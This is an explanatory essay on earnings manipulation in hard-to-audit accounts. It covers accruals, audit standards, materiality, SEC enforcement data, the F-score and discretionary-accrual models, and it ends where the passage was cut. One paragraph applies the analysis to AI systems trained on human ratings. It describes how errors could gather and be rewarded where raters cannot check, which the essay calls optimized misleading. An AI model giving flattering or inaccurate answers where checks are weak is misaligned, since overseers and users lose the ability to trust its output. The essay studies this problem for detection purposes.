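# Earnings manipulation in hard-to-audit accounts, and what it teaches about detecting misleading AI systems

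## The accounts, the auditors and the inference from where errors fall

Earnings management is a manager's use of reporting choices or business decisions to move reported profit toward a desired figure, within the accounting rules or outside them. Managers prepare the accounts, and they often care what profit is reported because bonuses, loan terms and share prices can all depend on it. Independent auditors check the accounts, but some parts are far easier to check than others. Accounting researchers have built statistical measures of earnings management since the 1980s, and they have long asked whether managers misreport most where auditors can check least. If managers do, a harder question is whether that pattern is evidence of intent. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question about systems trained on human ratings.

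### Cash, accruals and one bad-debt estimate

A company's profit for a year can differ from the change in its cash. For example, a workshop spends 60 in cash on wood and wages to make café chairs. In December it delivers the chairs to several small cafés for 100 on credit, which they will pay in the new year. The workshop's cash has fallen by 60, but accountants count a sale like this when the seller delivers the goods, so the year's accounts show revenue of 100 and costs of 60, a profit of 40. The part of profit that does not come from cash received or paid in the period is called an accrual.

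Some of the cafés will close before they pay. The workshop has to estimate how much of the 100 it will never collect and subtract that estimate, the allowance for bad debts, from profit. Suppose the manager first records an allowance of 2 and then changes it to 8.

| | Allowance of 2 | Allowance of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit sales | 100 | 100 |
| Costs paid in cash | −60 | −60 |
| Expected bad debts | −2 | −8 |
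| **Profit this year** | **38** | **32** |
| Cash flow this year | −60 | −60 |
| Accruals (profit minus cash flow) | 98 | 92 |
| Effect on next year's profit if the cafés pay 95 | −3 | +3 |
| Profit from the sale over both years | 35 | 35 |

Both columns cover the same transactions. The manager changed one estimate about the future, and profit fell by 6, about 16 percent. The choice doesn't change total profit over two years, because the cafés pay the same amount either way and next year's accounts absorb any error in the estimate. The manager controls only the year in which the profit appears. *Discretionary-Accruals Models and Audit Qualifications* (Bartov, Gul and Tsui, 2000) describes much of the research on earnings management as a study of how managers shift reported income between years. Researchers who see only published accounts look for such shifts in discretionary accruals, the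 part of a firm's accruals that a statistical model of normal accruals does not explain.

### What an auditor can check

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Under its *AS 1000* (2024), which sets out an auditor's general duties, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for an opinion on them. To give a clean opinion, the auditor needs "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This means a high level of confidence but not certainty, partly because people who commit fraud also hide it. The PCAOB's standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, acknowledges that a properly performed audit can miss a material fraud because managers may forge documents, outsiders may collude with them, and auditors are not trained as experts in authenticating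 documents.

Audits do seem to change the figures. Bartov and colleagues cite Kinney and Martin's review of nine studies, which concluded that auditing reduces upward bias in profit and net assets. This implies that managers' drafts tended to overstate both before the audit, which could reflect either manipulation or ordinary optimism.

How much an auditor can find out depends on the item. The workshop's bank balance is an existing fact that the bank knows, so the auditor can write to the bank and receive the reply directly, without either letter passing through the workshop. The auditor can also leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. This procedure is called confirmation, and the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) bases it on the principle that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

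The cafés' debts are partly like this. A café can confirm that it owes the workshop 5, but not that it will still be in business in March. The PCAOB's examples of what confirmation can establish include whether an asset exists, whether a sale took place and whether the list of debts is complete, but not what an asset is worth.

For the allowance, the auditor has to turn to the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, which covers accounting estimates and offers three approaches that can be used alone or together. The auditor can test the manager's method, for instance by checking whether the past payment records are accurate and whether the manager used them sensibly. The auditor can also make an independent estimate and compare it with the manager's, or check who has paid since the year ended. Later payments are the closest evidence to a letter from the bank, but some cafés will not have paid by the time the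 audit closes, and a café's failure in February after a kitchen fire is weak evidence of what a manager should have expected in December.

Suppose that after this work the auditor thinks 5 is the best estimate and anything from 3 to 7 is reasonable, but the manager has recorded 2. Under *AS 2810* (2010), the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, the auditor counts only the distance to the nearest reasonable figure as a misstatement. That distance is 1, although the recorded profit of 38 is 3 higher than the best estimate implies. If the manager had recorded 3, the auditor would ordinarily have had no misstatement to report. A manager has no such room with a bank balance. The general term for this difference is verifiability, meaning how likely a competent checker with the usual time and evidence is to find that a given statement is wrong.

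Whether a misstatement of 1 matters depends on whether it is material. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, which takes its test from the Supreme Court, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the total mix of information. To plan an audit, the auditor also has to set an amount for materiality, and then a lower amount for individual accounts so that many small misstatements do not add up to a large one. The Journal of Accountancy describes reliance on thresholds such as 5 percent as common. Five percent of the workshop's profit of 38 is 1.9, so the misstatement of 1 would be immaterial on size alone.

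Managers who know the materiality threshold can keep misstatements below it to avoid correcting them. In the 1990s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, noticed what it called an increasing practice among some companies of using "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings. Its staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which says that a misstatement is not immaterial simply because it falls below a numerical threshold. Managers also judge some errors above the usual threshold to be immaterial. For *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson read companies' correspondence with the SEC and found that in most of the cases they reviewed, managers judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a lot. The SEC was already asking questions in those cases, so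 they are a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

### Misstatement, earnings management and fraud

A misstatement is a figure in the accounts that departs from what the accounting rules require, whatever the cause. An estimate that turns out wrong need not be a misstatement if it was reasonable on the evidence at the time. Earnings management depends on the manager's purpose, and it can leave every figure within the rules. Fraud, as auditors use the word, requires both a purpose and a misstatement. The PCAOB defines it as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud* reports that a new standard from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, does not change the AICPA's definition of fraud.

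An intentional misstatement of any size is an irregularity and an unintentional one is an error, but usage varies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, notes in *Financial Restatements* (2006) that its earlier report called both kinds irregularities.

Each boundary has borderline cases. For the one between earnings management and misstatement, suppose the workshop's bank can call in a loan if profit drops below 36. The best estimate of bad debts gives a profit of 35. The manager instead records an allowance of 3, which is also reasonable, reports a profit of 37 and keeps the loan. Suppose the manager also chooses the reasonable figure that raises profit when estimating the cost of the guarantee on the chairs and the working life of the saws. No single estimate is a misstatement, but the PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether such a pattern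 of choices indicates bias, and whether that bias, together with any uncorrected misstatements, makes the accounts as a whole materially wrong.

An aggressive reading of an accounting rule falls between earnings management and fraud. Suppose the workshop books a December sale to a café that may return the chairs until Easter, and the manager has found an interpretation that allows this. The interpretation may be right. If it is wrong, the manager will say it was "aggressive rather than indefensible", a phrase from the PCAOB's list of ways managers rationalize a material misstatement. Feeling comfortable with the interpretation is therefore no defense against a charge of fraud, though it makes the charge harder to prove.

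A misstatement can begin as an error and later become fraud, if someone deliberately leaves it in the accounts. For example, a clerk mistypes a formula and the allowance comes out 1 too low. The auditor points this out, but the manager declines to fix it, saying it is small, while promptly fixing another error that had made profit look too low. The PCAOB treats this kind of selective correction as a form of management bias, and says an intentional misstatement can be material even when the amount is relatively small. Whether the misstatement is fraud now depends on the manager's intent, which the PCAOB acknowledges is difficult to determine. A missing contract may point to fraud, or somebody may have misfiled it. Courts and researchers have devised their own tests for distinguishing error from fraud.

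### From the place of the errors to the purpose behind them

Direct evidence of purpose, such as an incriminating email, is rare. It is tempting to argue instead from where the errors fall. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Misstatements cluster where checking is weak.
2. Honest error would not cluster there as much, or would not lean in the same direction.
3. The reporter gains from the misstatements.
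4. So the reporter chose them.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty even if all three premises are true. A manager can gain from an honest mistake. The argument works by comparing explanations, and the comparison has a simple form:

odds of intent after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern if intentional) ÷ P(pattern if honest)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one firm in ten manipulates its accounts and that 80 percent of manipulators show the clustered, profitable pattern. If only 10 percent of honest firms also show it, a firm with the pattern has about a 47 percent chance of being a manipulator. If 60 percent of honest firms show it, the chance is about 13 percent, barely above the 10 percent base rate. The result depends heavily on how often honest firms show the pattern, which is the last term in the formula and the subject of premise 2.

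It is also the difficult premise, because items that are hard to check are usually hard to estimate as well. An honest manager might get the cash balance right to within 0.1 and miss the best estimate of bad debts by 3 in either direction. Every error larger than 1 will then be in the bad-debt allowance, even though nobody put it there deliberately. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on estimates, the subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty that make an estimate hard to get right also leave it open to management bias.

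Auditing also makes errors cluster in the accounts that are hardest to check. If honest errors affect 10 in every 100 items in all accounts, and auditors catch nine in ten of those in cash but only three in ten of those in estimates, the published accounts will contain 1 error per 100 cash items and 7 per 100 estimates.

The direction of errors is the better clue, since honest mistakes about bad debts should fall on both sides of the true figure. An error that benefits the reporter, such as one that raises a firm's profit, is a favorable error. An account in which nearly all the errors are favorable is harder to excuse than one that just has many errors. But honest errors can also be mostly favorable, because a manager who believes in the business will expect its customers to pay. The PCAOB warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that agrees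 with it. Auditors who do this will miss sincere optimism as easily as deliberate overstatement. Premise 2 therefore needs an honest baseline, which is the amount, place and direction of error to expect from a reporter who is not trying to mislead. For a forecast, that baseline is above zero, and it may not be evenly split between high and low errors.

The other premises have more ordinary problems. Premise 1 requires a count of misstatements, and the available counts mix causes. The GAO counted 1,390 restatements, which are announcements that a company is correcting earlier results, between July 2002 and September 2005. These include both frauds and errors, and only the cases that somebody found. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy after the fact. A manager facing the bank's loan condition gains from an allowance of 2, but a manager who has had a very good year may prefer 8, to save some profit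 for a poor one. Anyone who decides what the manager wanted only after seeing which way the error went can make either figure look like manipulation. Evidence of the motive has to come from a separate source, such as a loan contract or a bonus plan.

The same argument can be made about AI systems, because developers train many of them on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare the systems' answers, and the training makes answers like the well-rated ones more common. A rater can check a sum, or a quotation against an open page, but has little chance of checking a summary of a 400-page file in five minutes. An error in that summary may not lower its rating, and may even raise it if the error makes the answer look more complete. So errors could gather where raters cannot check and could be rewarded there, much as in premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 is again in doubt, since a question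 that is hard for the rater is often hard for the system. The word "chose" in the conclusion is harder to apply to an AI system than to a manager, who made a decision. Training could preserve favorable errors whether or not the system has anything like an intention, and error that persists or grows because it wins approval in this way is optimized misleading.

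## Which accounts are hard to audit, and whether misstatements cluster there

Premise 1 holds that misstatements cluster where checking is weak. Testing it requires ranking accounts by how hard they are to check, then counting the misstatements in each. Both steps are difficult, and the evidence so far only partly supports the premise.

### What makes an account hard to check

Verifiability is the chance that a competent checker with the usual time and evidence will detect a given misstatement. People often confuse it with three other properties. Estimation uncertainty is how far a careful, honest estimate may be from the eventual outcome. Complexity is the number of steps and rules between the raw records and the reported figure. Freedom of choice is the range of treatments the accounting rules permit.

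An item can have any of these and still be easy to check. A toy shop that accepts returned Christmas presents until the end of January can only guess on December 31 how many will come back, but the auditor arrives in February, when the returns are in the stockroom. The yearly adjustment to the interest cost of a bond issued above its face value takes a page of arithmetic, but anyone with the contract and a spreadsheet can redo it. The rules may let a workshop spread the cost of its saws evenly over their working life or put more of it in the early years, but the auditor can easily see which method the manager picked.

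A false statement can also be very hard to catch without any of them. Suppose the workshop delivers chairs to a café owned by the manager's cousin, who has privately agreed to send them back in January. The amount is certain, and this is clearly not a sale under the rules. But the café will confirm the debt if the auditor writes to it, and nobody has written down the promise to take the chairs back.

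Some parts of a single account can also be much easier to verify than others. Receivables, for example, cover both what the cafés owe and how much of it they will pay. Any ranking of whole accounts averages over these differences.

### How researchers have measured it

To measure directly how hard an account is to audit, someone would have to plant known errors in it and count how many the auditors found. Researchers who work from published accounts use indirect measures instead.

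Richardson, Sloan and colleagues (2005), in *Accrual reliability, earnings persistence and stock prices*, sorted the accruals on the balance sheet into categories and rated each category for reliability. They then tested whether less reliable accruals have lower persistence, meaning that they carry over less into the next year's profit. The test builds on Sloan, in *Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows*, who had shown that the persistence of profit depends on how much of it is cash and how much is accruals. The usual regression is:

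profit next year = b₀ + b₁ × cash flow this year + b₂ × accruals this year + error

Researchers regularly find that b₂ is smaller than b₁. Mistaken estimates are one possible reason, since a bad-debt allowance that is too low raises this year's profit at the expense of next year's. Statistical theory also predicts that errors will weaken the estimated link. In the simplest case, where the reported accrual equals the correct accrual plus an unrelated error, the coefficient shrinks by this factor:

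variance of correct accruals ÷ (variance of correct accruals + variance of errors)

If errors make up a quarter of the variance in reported accruals, the coefficient falls to three quarters of its proper value.

Richardson and colleagues found that the accruals they had rated less reliable generally persisted less, and that investors did not fully anticipate this. Their result cannot separate honest from deliberate misstatements, because both lower persistence.

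A cruder measure, the share of "soft" assets, needs only three figures from the balance sheet:

soft assets = (total assets − cash − property, plant and equipment) ÷ total assets

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, used this share because they expected managers to have more room to adjust short-term profit when more of a firm's assets depend on assumptions and forecasts. They cite Barton and Simko's work on firms' odds of reporting a given earnings surprise, in which the coefficient on working capital (which includes inventory and unpaid customer bills) was 9 to 28 times larger than the coefficient on property, plant and equipment.

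The soft-asset share reflects the manager's freedom more than the auditor's chance of finding an error. It counts a factory as hard and a customer's debt as soft, even if the customer has confirmed the debt in writing. Dechow and colleagues acknowledge that managers can also inflate the value of a factory, by recording ordinary running costs as part of it or by delaying a write-off.

### The objection from 32 types of accrual

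Low persistence may have little to do with unreliable estimates. Dechow, Larson and Resutek (2021), in *The effect of accrual heterogeneity on accrual quality inferences*, examined a catch-all item in Compustat, a standard database of company accounts. The item combines many non-cash adjustments, including bad-debt expense, warranty reserves, write-downs and changes in market value. They traced it to more than 100,000 line items in companies' filings for 1995 to 2016 and sorted these into 32 types. On average, a dollar of these accruals was followed by 60 cents less profit the next year than a dollar of cash flow was, but the gap varied widely between types.

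Much of the variation in persistence followed the accounting rules. Some accruals adjust an asset to its current market price. If market prices follow a random walk, this year's gain does not help predict next year's, so these accruals should not persist even when they are measured perfectly. Managers have almost no discretion over gains on exchange-traded shares, and auditors can look up the price, yet accruals of this kind persist very little. Bad-debt expense depends on the manager's judgment, but it also moves with sales, which are fairly stable from year to year, and it persists more than the average accrual in the group. Ranking reliability by persistence would therefore place bad-debt estimates above gains based on quoted share prices.

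Estimation error could still explain the pattern if errors were largest where the rules call for revaluation. Dechow and colleagues tested this in the 2021 paper by modeling how much error could affect persistence, and found that even high assumed levels of error could not produce the differences they saw. The shrinkage factor above helps explain why, since error alone could push a coefficient close to zero only if it made up nearly all the variation in the reported figure.

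Larson, Sloan and Zha Giedt (2017), in *Defining, Measuring and Modeling Accruals*, found that low persistence was mainly caused by asset write-downs, which tend to come when a business is doing badly. Sloan had earlier helped popularize the explanation that unreliable estimates were the cause. Low persistence is therefore now only weak confirmation of the 2005 ratings, though the finding doesn't prove them wrong, since Richardson and colleagues based them on the nature of each category.

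### The firms in the SEC's cases

Enforcement cases offer more direct evidence. Since 1982 the SEC has published releases about its actions over accounting and auditing misconduct. Dechow and colleagues read the 2,190 releases issued up to June 2005 that named a company, which covered 896 firms. They excluded cases about other matters, such as bribes, and cases they could not link to particular reporting periods. This left 676 firms that the SEC accused of misstating their accounts.

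Firms typically neither admit nor deny the SEC's allegations. But the SEC acts only when it believes it has established intent or gross negligence, so these cases are much closer to irregularities than the restatements in the GAO's count are. The study does not use the GAO's list because it includes many small mistakes and misreadings of the rules.

Soft assets averaged 64.2 percent of total assets in the years these firms overstated profit, compared with 50.9 percent for all firms in Compustat. The statistical evidence for this difference was stronger than for any other characteristic compared. In the same firms' earlier years, the share averaged 59.5 percent.

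Some of the increase may come from the misstatements themselves, because an invented credit sale creates an invented customer debt, which is a soft asset. A firm would have to add false soft assets worth roughly 15 percent of its original total assets to raise its soft-asset share from 59.5 percent to about 65 percent, and about 37 percent to raise it from the general average of 50.9 percent to 64.2 percent. The releases do not report amounts consistently enough to check whether misstatements were this large, but those are large figures for an average case, so false assets probably do not account for the whole difference.

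Both soft assets and misstatements vary by industry. Soft assets average 59 percent of total assets in retail and 28 percent in utilities, and computer firms made up 20 percent of misstating firms but only 11 percent of all firms. But the link between soft assets and misstatement barely weakened when Dechow and colleagues controlled for the computer, retail and service industries.

The authors combined soft assets with other warning signs in a formula they call the F-score. Its simplest version starts with a weighted sum:

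L = −7.893 + 0.790 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × change in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × issuance

Accruals and the changes in receivables and inventory are fractions of average total assets. Issuance is 1 if the firm sold new shares or debt that year and 0 otherwise. The next steps turn L into a probability and divide it by the average probability in the sample:

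p = e^L ÷ (1 + e^L)

F = p ÷ 0.0037

Of 133,461 firm-years (one firm's accounts for one year), 494 were misstated, a rate of 0.0037. A firm with an F-score of 1 is as likely to have misstated its accounts as one picked at random.

For the energy company Enron in 2000, soft assets were 80 percent of total assets, receivables had grown by an amount equal to 18 percent of assets, and cash sales had more than doubled. These and the other inputs give L = −4.575 and p = 0.0102, for an F-score of 2.76. Soft assets influence the score more than any other variable. With the other variables at their averages, moving a firm from the lower to the upper quartile of soft assets raises its F-score from 0.49 to 1.08, while the same move for the change in receivables adds only 0.10.

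| F-score above | Misstating firm-years flagged | Other firm-years flagged | Misstating cases among all those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 339 of 494 (68.6%) | 48,282 of 132,967 (36.3%) | 1 in 143 |
| 2.45 | 93 of 494 (18.8%) | 6,665 of 132,967 (5.0%) | 1 in 73 |

Without the formula, the chance of a misstatement is 1 in 270. A score above 1 roughly doubles that chance but leaves it under 1 percent, which is the base-rate problem from the comparison of honest and dishonest firms. The formula does seem to work on new data. A version fitted to years up to 1998 caught 74 percent of misstating firm-years from 1999 to 2002 while flagging 38 percent of other firm-years.

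Some of the false alarms may be firms that misstated their accounts without being caught by the SEC, or that managed earnings within the rules. The misstating firms already had an average F-score of about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatements the SEC identified. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers may have used all the discretion the accounting rules allowed before breaking them. They also suggest that accruals may have been high in those years because managers were honestly optimistic, and built up inventory and extended credit for growth that never came.

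The F-score has a more basic limitation as a test of premise 1, because it identifies firms and the premise is about accounts. A firm with many soft assets could have misstated something other than those assets.

### The accounts those firms misstated

Dechow and colleagues also recorded which accounts each firm had misstated, according to the releases. One firm can appear in several rows.

| Account | Share of the 676 firms |
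|---|---|
| Revenue | 54.0% |
| Costs recorded as assets, and assets without their own row | 27.2% |
| Other expenses and shareholders' equity | 25.1% |
| Receivables | 19.1% |
| Inventory | 13.2% |
| Cost of goods sold | 11.4% |
| Liabilities | 7.4% |
| Reserves | 5.9% |
| Allowance for bad debts | 4.3% |
| Marketable securities | 3.6% |
| Payables | 1.6% |

Revenue is at the top of the ranking, though an auditor can often confirm it with customers, and the bad-debt allowance, which is an estimate, is near the bottom. This order would be surprising if "hard to audit" meant "depends on an estimate".

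The details of the revenue cases make this less surprising. Some companies booked the next quarter's sales early. ZZZZ Best invented sales, and Florafax International shipped goods that customers had not authorized. Others sold to related parties or gave customers return rights that meant the deal did not count as a sale, much like the deal with the cousin's café. Many of these schemes involved real goods and real money, so an auditor who checked only deliveries and payments might have found nothing wrong. Cash sales grew by 49 percent on average in misstating years, against 21 percent for all firms, although the researchers had expected them to fall.

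So revenue could fit premise 1 if false sales of this kind are harder to catch than other false statements. The SEC's cases cannot establish that. Without separate evidence of how hard each account is to audit, anyone could defend the premise by calling an account hard to audit after misstatements turn up in it.

Receivables and inventory are just as ambiguous, because the table does not separate false quantities from inflated values. An auditor can count the chairs in a warehouse, but valuing them requires judging whether anyone will buy them.

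Revenue may also come first because it is large and nearly every company has some. In the workshop, a 5 percent increase in revenue adds as much to profit as removing an entire bad-debt allowance of 5. A fair comparison would divide the misstatements in each account by the opportunities for misstatement, measured by the number of entries or the money passing through the account, for example, but the table doesn't include those figures.

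The coding also causes problems. A false credit sale inflates receivables until someone pays the debt or writes it off, yet far more firms appear under revenue than under receivables. The authors note that revenue cases often involve the bad-debt allowance as well, although only 4.3 percent of firms are in that row. The table has no row for cash, and the coding scheme would group a fake bank balance with costs recorded as assets. The table therefore cannot be used to compare cash with estimates, the comparison most important for premise 1.

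### What auditors noticed and let pass

Auditors also see attempts that never reach the published accounts. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage earnings. Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, gives the outcomes:

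| What the auditor did | Share of the 515 attempts |
|---|---|
| Required an adjustment | 44% |
| Let it stand for lack of convincing evidence that the client was wrong | 17% |
| Let it stand because the client had shown that it complied with the rules | 21% |
| Let it stand for other reasons, usually because it was immaterial | 18% |

The 17 percent directly supports the mechanism behind premise 1. In roughly 90 cases, an auditor thought the manager was manipulating profit but accepted the figure because they lacked proof.

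Auditors also let some attempts at earnings management stand because the attempts comply with the rules. Nelson and colleagues found that managers were more likely to make an attempt, and auditors less likely to adjust it, when the rule was imprecise and the manager had not structured the transaction around it, or when the rule was precise and the manager had structured the transaction to fit. Suppose a rule let companies book a sale only if the customer had less than 90 days to return the goods. A manager who wanted more revenue in December could offer contracts with an 89-day return period. The auditor could verify the contracts in full, and there would be no misstatement to find. Premise 1 is about misstatements, so cases like this do not refute it, but a researcher who counts earnings management instead will find some in the accounts that are easiest to check.

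Managers in the survey made more attempts to raise the current year's profit than to lower it, but auditors were more likely to require adjustments for the attempts that raised it. Published figures should therefore be less inflated than managers' drafts, and a researcher who sees only published figures will underestimate how often managers tried to inflate profit. Auditors were also more likely to require an adjustment when they considered the attempt material or when the client was small.

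The survey relies on auditors' memories and their beliefs about what clients intended. More seriously, it omits every attempt the auditors missed, and those should be most common in the accounts that are hardest to verify. *How Are Earnings Managed?* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2003) sorts the same 515 attempts by method and account, so it omits the missed attempts too.

### How detection distorts the counts

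A misstatement enters the SEC's case files only if the auditor misses it and someone finds it later. The expected count for an account is therefore:

misstatements discovered = misstatements in drafts × (1 − chance that the auditor finds one) × chance that someone finds it later

Low verifiability raises the middle term and probably lowers the last one. In the invented example below, managers misstate three accounts equally often, and the auditor and the later investigator have the same chance of finding each misstatement.

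| | Cash | Revenue | Bad-debt allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatements in managers' drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a checker finds one | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Left in the published accounts | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| Discovered later | 90 | 250 | 90 |

After the audit alone, most of the misstatements left in the published accounts are in the allowance for bad debts. But the misstatements that are discovered cluster in revenue, and the allowance appears to have as few as cash. Real investigators differ from auditors because they may have a whistleblower or the power to demand documents. Still, the SEC's files might show many misstatements in revenue and few in bad debts even if managers were no more likely to misstate revenue than other accounts.

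The SEC's choice of cases adds another selection effect. Because its budget is limited, it pursues cases where the evidence is strong. It finds them through tips, news reports, companies' own restatements, and its reviews of about a third of public companies each year. Large firms attract more attention, and the top tenth of firms by market value supplied 14.7 percent of the misstating firms, against 5.1 percent from the bottom tenth. Dechow and colleagues argue that selection is unlikely to explain all of their findings, because cases reach the SEC by so many routes. That argument is reasonable for the results about firms but weaker for the list of accounts, because the SEC has to prove its case however it found it, and it is easier to prove that someone forged an invoice than that an allowance was a dishonest guess.

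Stock-option backdating gives some idea of how many misstatements never become public. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies chose an earlier day when the price had been lower and pretended to have granted the options then. The executives received a hidden discount, and the companies overstated profit by leaving it out of their pay costs. Researchers can estimate these misstatements from public information, without waiting for a company to admit them.

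Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, identified firms that had, with 95 percent probability, materially misstated earnings through backdating. Only 11.5 percent of them later restated their accounts, compared with 16.1 percent of firms that met a stricter 99 percent standard. Heavy press coverage had already alerted company boards to the risk, so misstatements that attract less attention may come out even less often. These rates are for backdating alone, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for inventory or bad debts.

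The firms that restated were also unrepresentative. They were larger, had more independent boards and faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and their chief financial officers were less likely to have been involved in the backdating. They had lower discretionary accruals than the misreporting firms that did not restate. A researcher who tested discretionary accruals against a list of restatements could therefore count many misreporting firms with high accruals as honest, which would make the measure look worse than it is.

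### How much of premise 1 survives

Recent work has improved the prediction of misstatements, but a good predictor need not reveal which account is wrong. Parker, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, forecast material misstatements one and two years ahead and outperformed the benchmark models. Their most useful predictors included comprehensive income (a broad measure of profit), whether the firm was foreign, and the interest and penalties it had set aside in case the authorities rejected its tax claims. The amount set aside depends on a guess about how a dispute will end, but its usefulness as a predictor may not support premise 1. Like foreign status, which is not an account, it may only mark the kind of firm that misstates something else.

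Premise 1 is best supported as a claim about firms and audits. Firms in the SEC's cases hold more assets whose values depend on judgment, and auditors sometimes let suspected earnings management stand because they cannot prove it. The stronger claim, that harder-to-check accounts are more likely to contain misstatements, is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would have to rate how verifiable each account is before looking at where the misstatements were, then allow for the opportunities for misstatement in each account and for misstatements nobody found.

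## Discretionary accruals as a measure of departures from honest reporting

Premise 2 needs an honest baseline, but a company publishes only one set of accounts, and nobody can observe what an honest manager in the same position would have reported. Researchers therefore estimate the accruals that manager would have reported, and count the difference from the company's reported accruals as discretionary. Many studies use such measures. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026) cite a count by Breuer and Schütt of 93 earnings management studies in the leading accounting journals between 2016 and 2020.

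### From averages to the Jones model

The earliest baselines were simple averages. Healy (1985) studied bonus plans with a floor and a cap. Managers whose profit is above the cap, or too far below the floor to reach it, do better to save some profit for later, because reporting it this year would not raise their bonus. Healy found that total accruals, as a share of assets, were lower on average in years like these than in other years, which in effect served as the baseline. DeAngelo (1986) instead used the company's accruals from the year before.

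Both methods assume that honest accruals stay about the same size, which is wrong for a growing business. If the workshop sells twice as many chairs on credit, the cafés will owe it about twice as much in December, and its accruals will rise even if the manager reports honestly.

Jones (1991) tried to allow for this. She studied American companies that wanted protection from imports and so had a reason to look unprofitable while the government investigated. Her model predicts a company's accruals from its revenue growth and its equipment:

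TAᵢₜ ÷ Aᵢₜ₋₁ = β₀ × (1 ÷ Aᵢₜ₋₁) + β₁ × (ΔREVᵢₜ ÷ Aᵢₜ₋₁) + β₂ × (PPEᵢₜ ÷ Aᵢₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

- i is the company and t is the year.
- TA is total accruals. Some researchers calculate it as profit minus operating cash flow. Others start from the balance sheet, taking the change in current assets other than cash, minus the change in current liabilities other than debt, minus depreciation.
- A is total assets, measured at the start of the year.
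- ΔREV is the change in revenue from the year before.
- PPE is property, plant and equipment.
- β₀, β₁ and β₂ are coefficients that the researcher estimates from data.
- ε is the residual, the part of accruals that the other terms do not explain. Researchers use it as their measure of discretionary accruals.

β₁ should be positive, because growing sales usually bring larger customer debts and inventories. β₂ should be negative because of depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines, which lowers profit without using any cash.

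Jones estimated the coefficients from each company's own earlier years. Most later researchers estimate them across companies instead. In *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures*, a 2002 draft of a paper published in 2005, Kothari, Leone and Wasley ran a separate regression for each industry and year with at least ten companies. This needs less history, but it defines "normal" as whatever the company's competitors did that year. If the whole industry inflates its profit by the same amount, that amount becomes part of the baseline. Residuals from an ordinary regression also average zero, so they can show which companies have higher accruals than their peers, but not how much manipulation there is overall.

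The original model also understates manipulation when a manager invents credit sales. A false credit sale raises revenue as well as receivables, so the model predicts higher accruals and classifies part of the false sale as normal. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) proposed the modified Jones model, which replaces ΔREV with ΔREV − ΔREC, where ΔREC is the change in receivables. They estimated the coefficients on earlier years with the original formula, assuming that revenue in those years was honest, and subtracted ΔREC only in the year under suspicion. Researchers who compare companies within a single year have no earlier honest period, so they usually subtract ΔREC for every company. This treats all growth in credit sales as suspicious, though most of it is probably genuine.

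### What one residual is worth

Suppose a furniture company starts the year with assets of 1,000. Its revenue rises by 100, its receivables rise by 40, and it has property, plant and equipment of 500. The estimated coefficients are 0.10 on revenue growth and −0.06 on equipment, and the example leaves out the β₀ term. The company reports accruals of 20. Under the modified Jones model:

normal accruals = 0.10 × (100 − 40) − 0.06 × 500 = 6 − 30 = −24

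discretionary accruals = 20 − (−24) = 44

The original model would give normal accruals of −20 and discretionary accruals of 40. Either way, the company's profit seems to include unexplained accruals equal to about 4 percent of its assets.

Whether 44 is a large residual depends on how much residuals vary among companies. Suppose their standard deviation is 9 percent of assets, or 90 for a company of this size. A residual of 44 is then about half a standard deviation above zero. If residuals follow a normal distribution, about 31 percent of companies that manipulated nothing would have one at least as large.

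This adds little, as the odds formula from the discussion of intent shows. Suppose one company in ten manipulates its accounts, and each manipulator adds 2 percent of assets to its accruals. A residual of 4.4 percent is then about 1.09 times as likely from a manipulator as from an honest company, so the chance that this company is a manipulator rises from 10 percent to 10.8 percent.

Averages over many companies are much more informative, because unrelated errors tend to cancel. The t-statistic measures how large an average is compared with its expected random variation:

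t = average residual ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of companies)

If managers in a group add an average of 2 percent of assets, a researcher needs 81 companies for an expected t-statistic of 2, since 2 ÷ (9 ÷ √81) = 2. If they add an average of 1 percent, the researcher needs 324 companies. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a t-statistic of about 2, so even at these sample sizes, roughly half of samples would miss it by chance.

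A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect that exists. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that all the models they examined had low power to detect manipulation of a plausible size, which they put at 1 to 5 percent of assets. Kothari and colleagues tested a later version of the method by adding known amounts to the estimated discretionary accruals of companies in samples of 100. The test detected an addition of 2 percent of assets in about 30 to 50 percent of samples, and an addition of 4 percent in about 90 percent. Adding 4 percent of assets would nearly double the profit of a company that earns 5 percent of assets, so a manager could do a great deal of damage with manipulation well below the level that these tests detect reliably.

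### What else is in the residual

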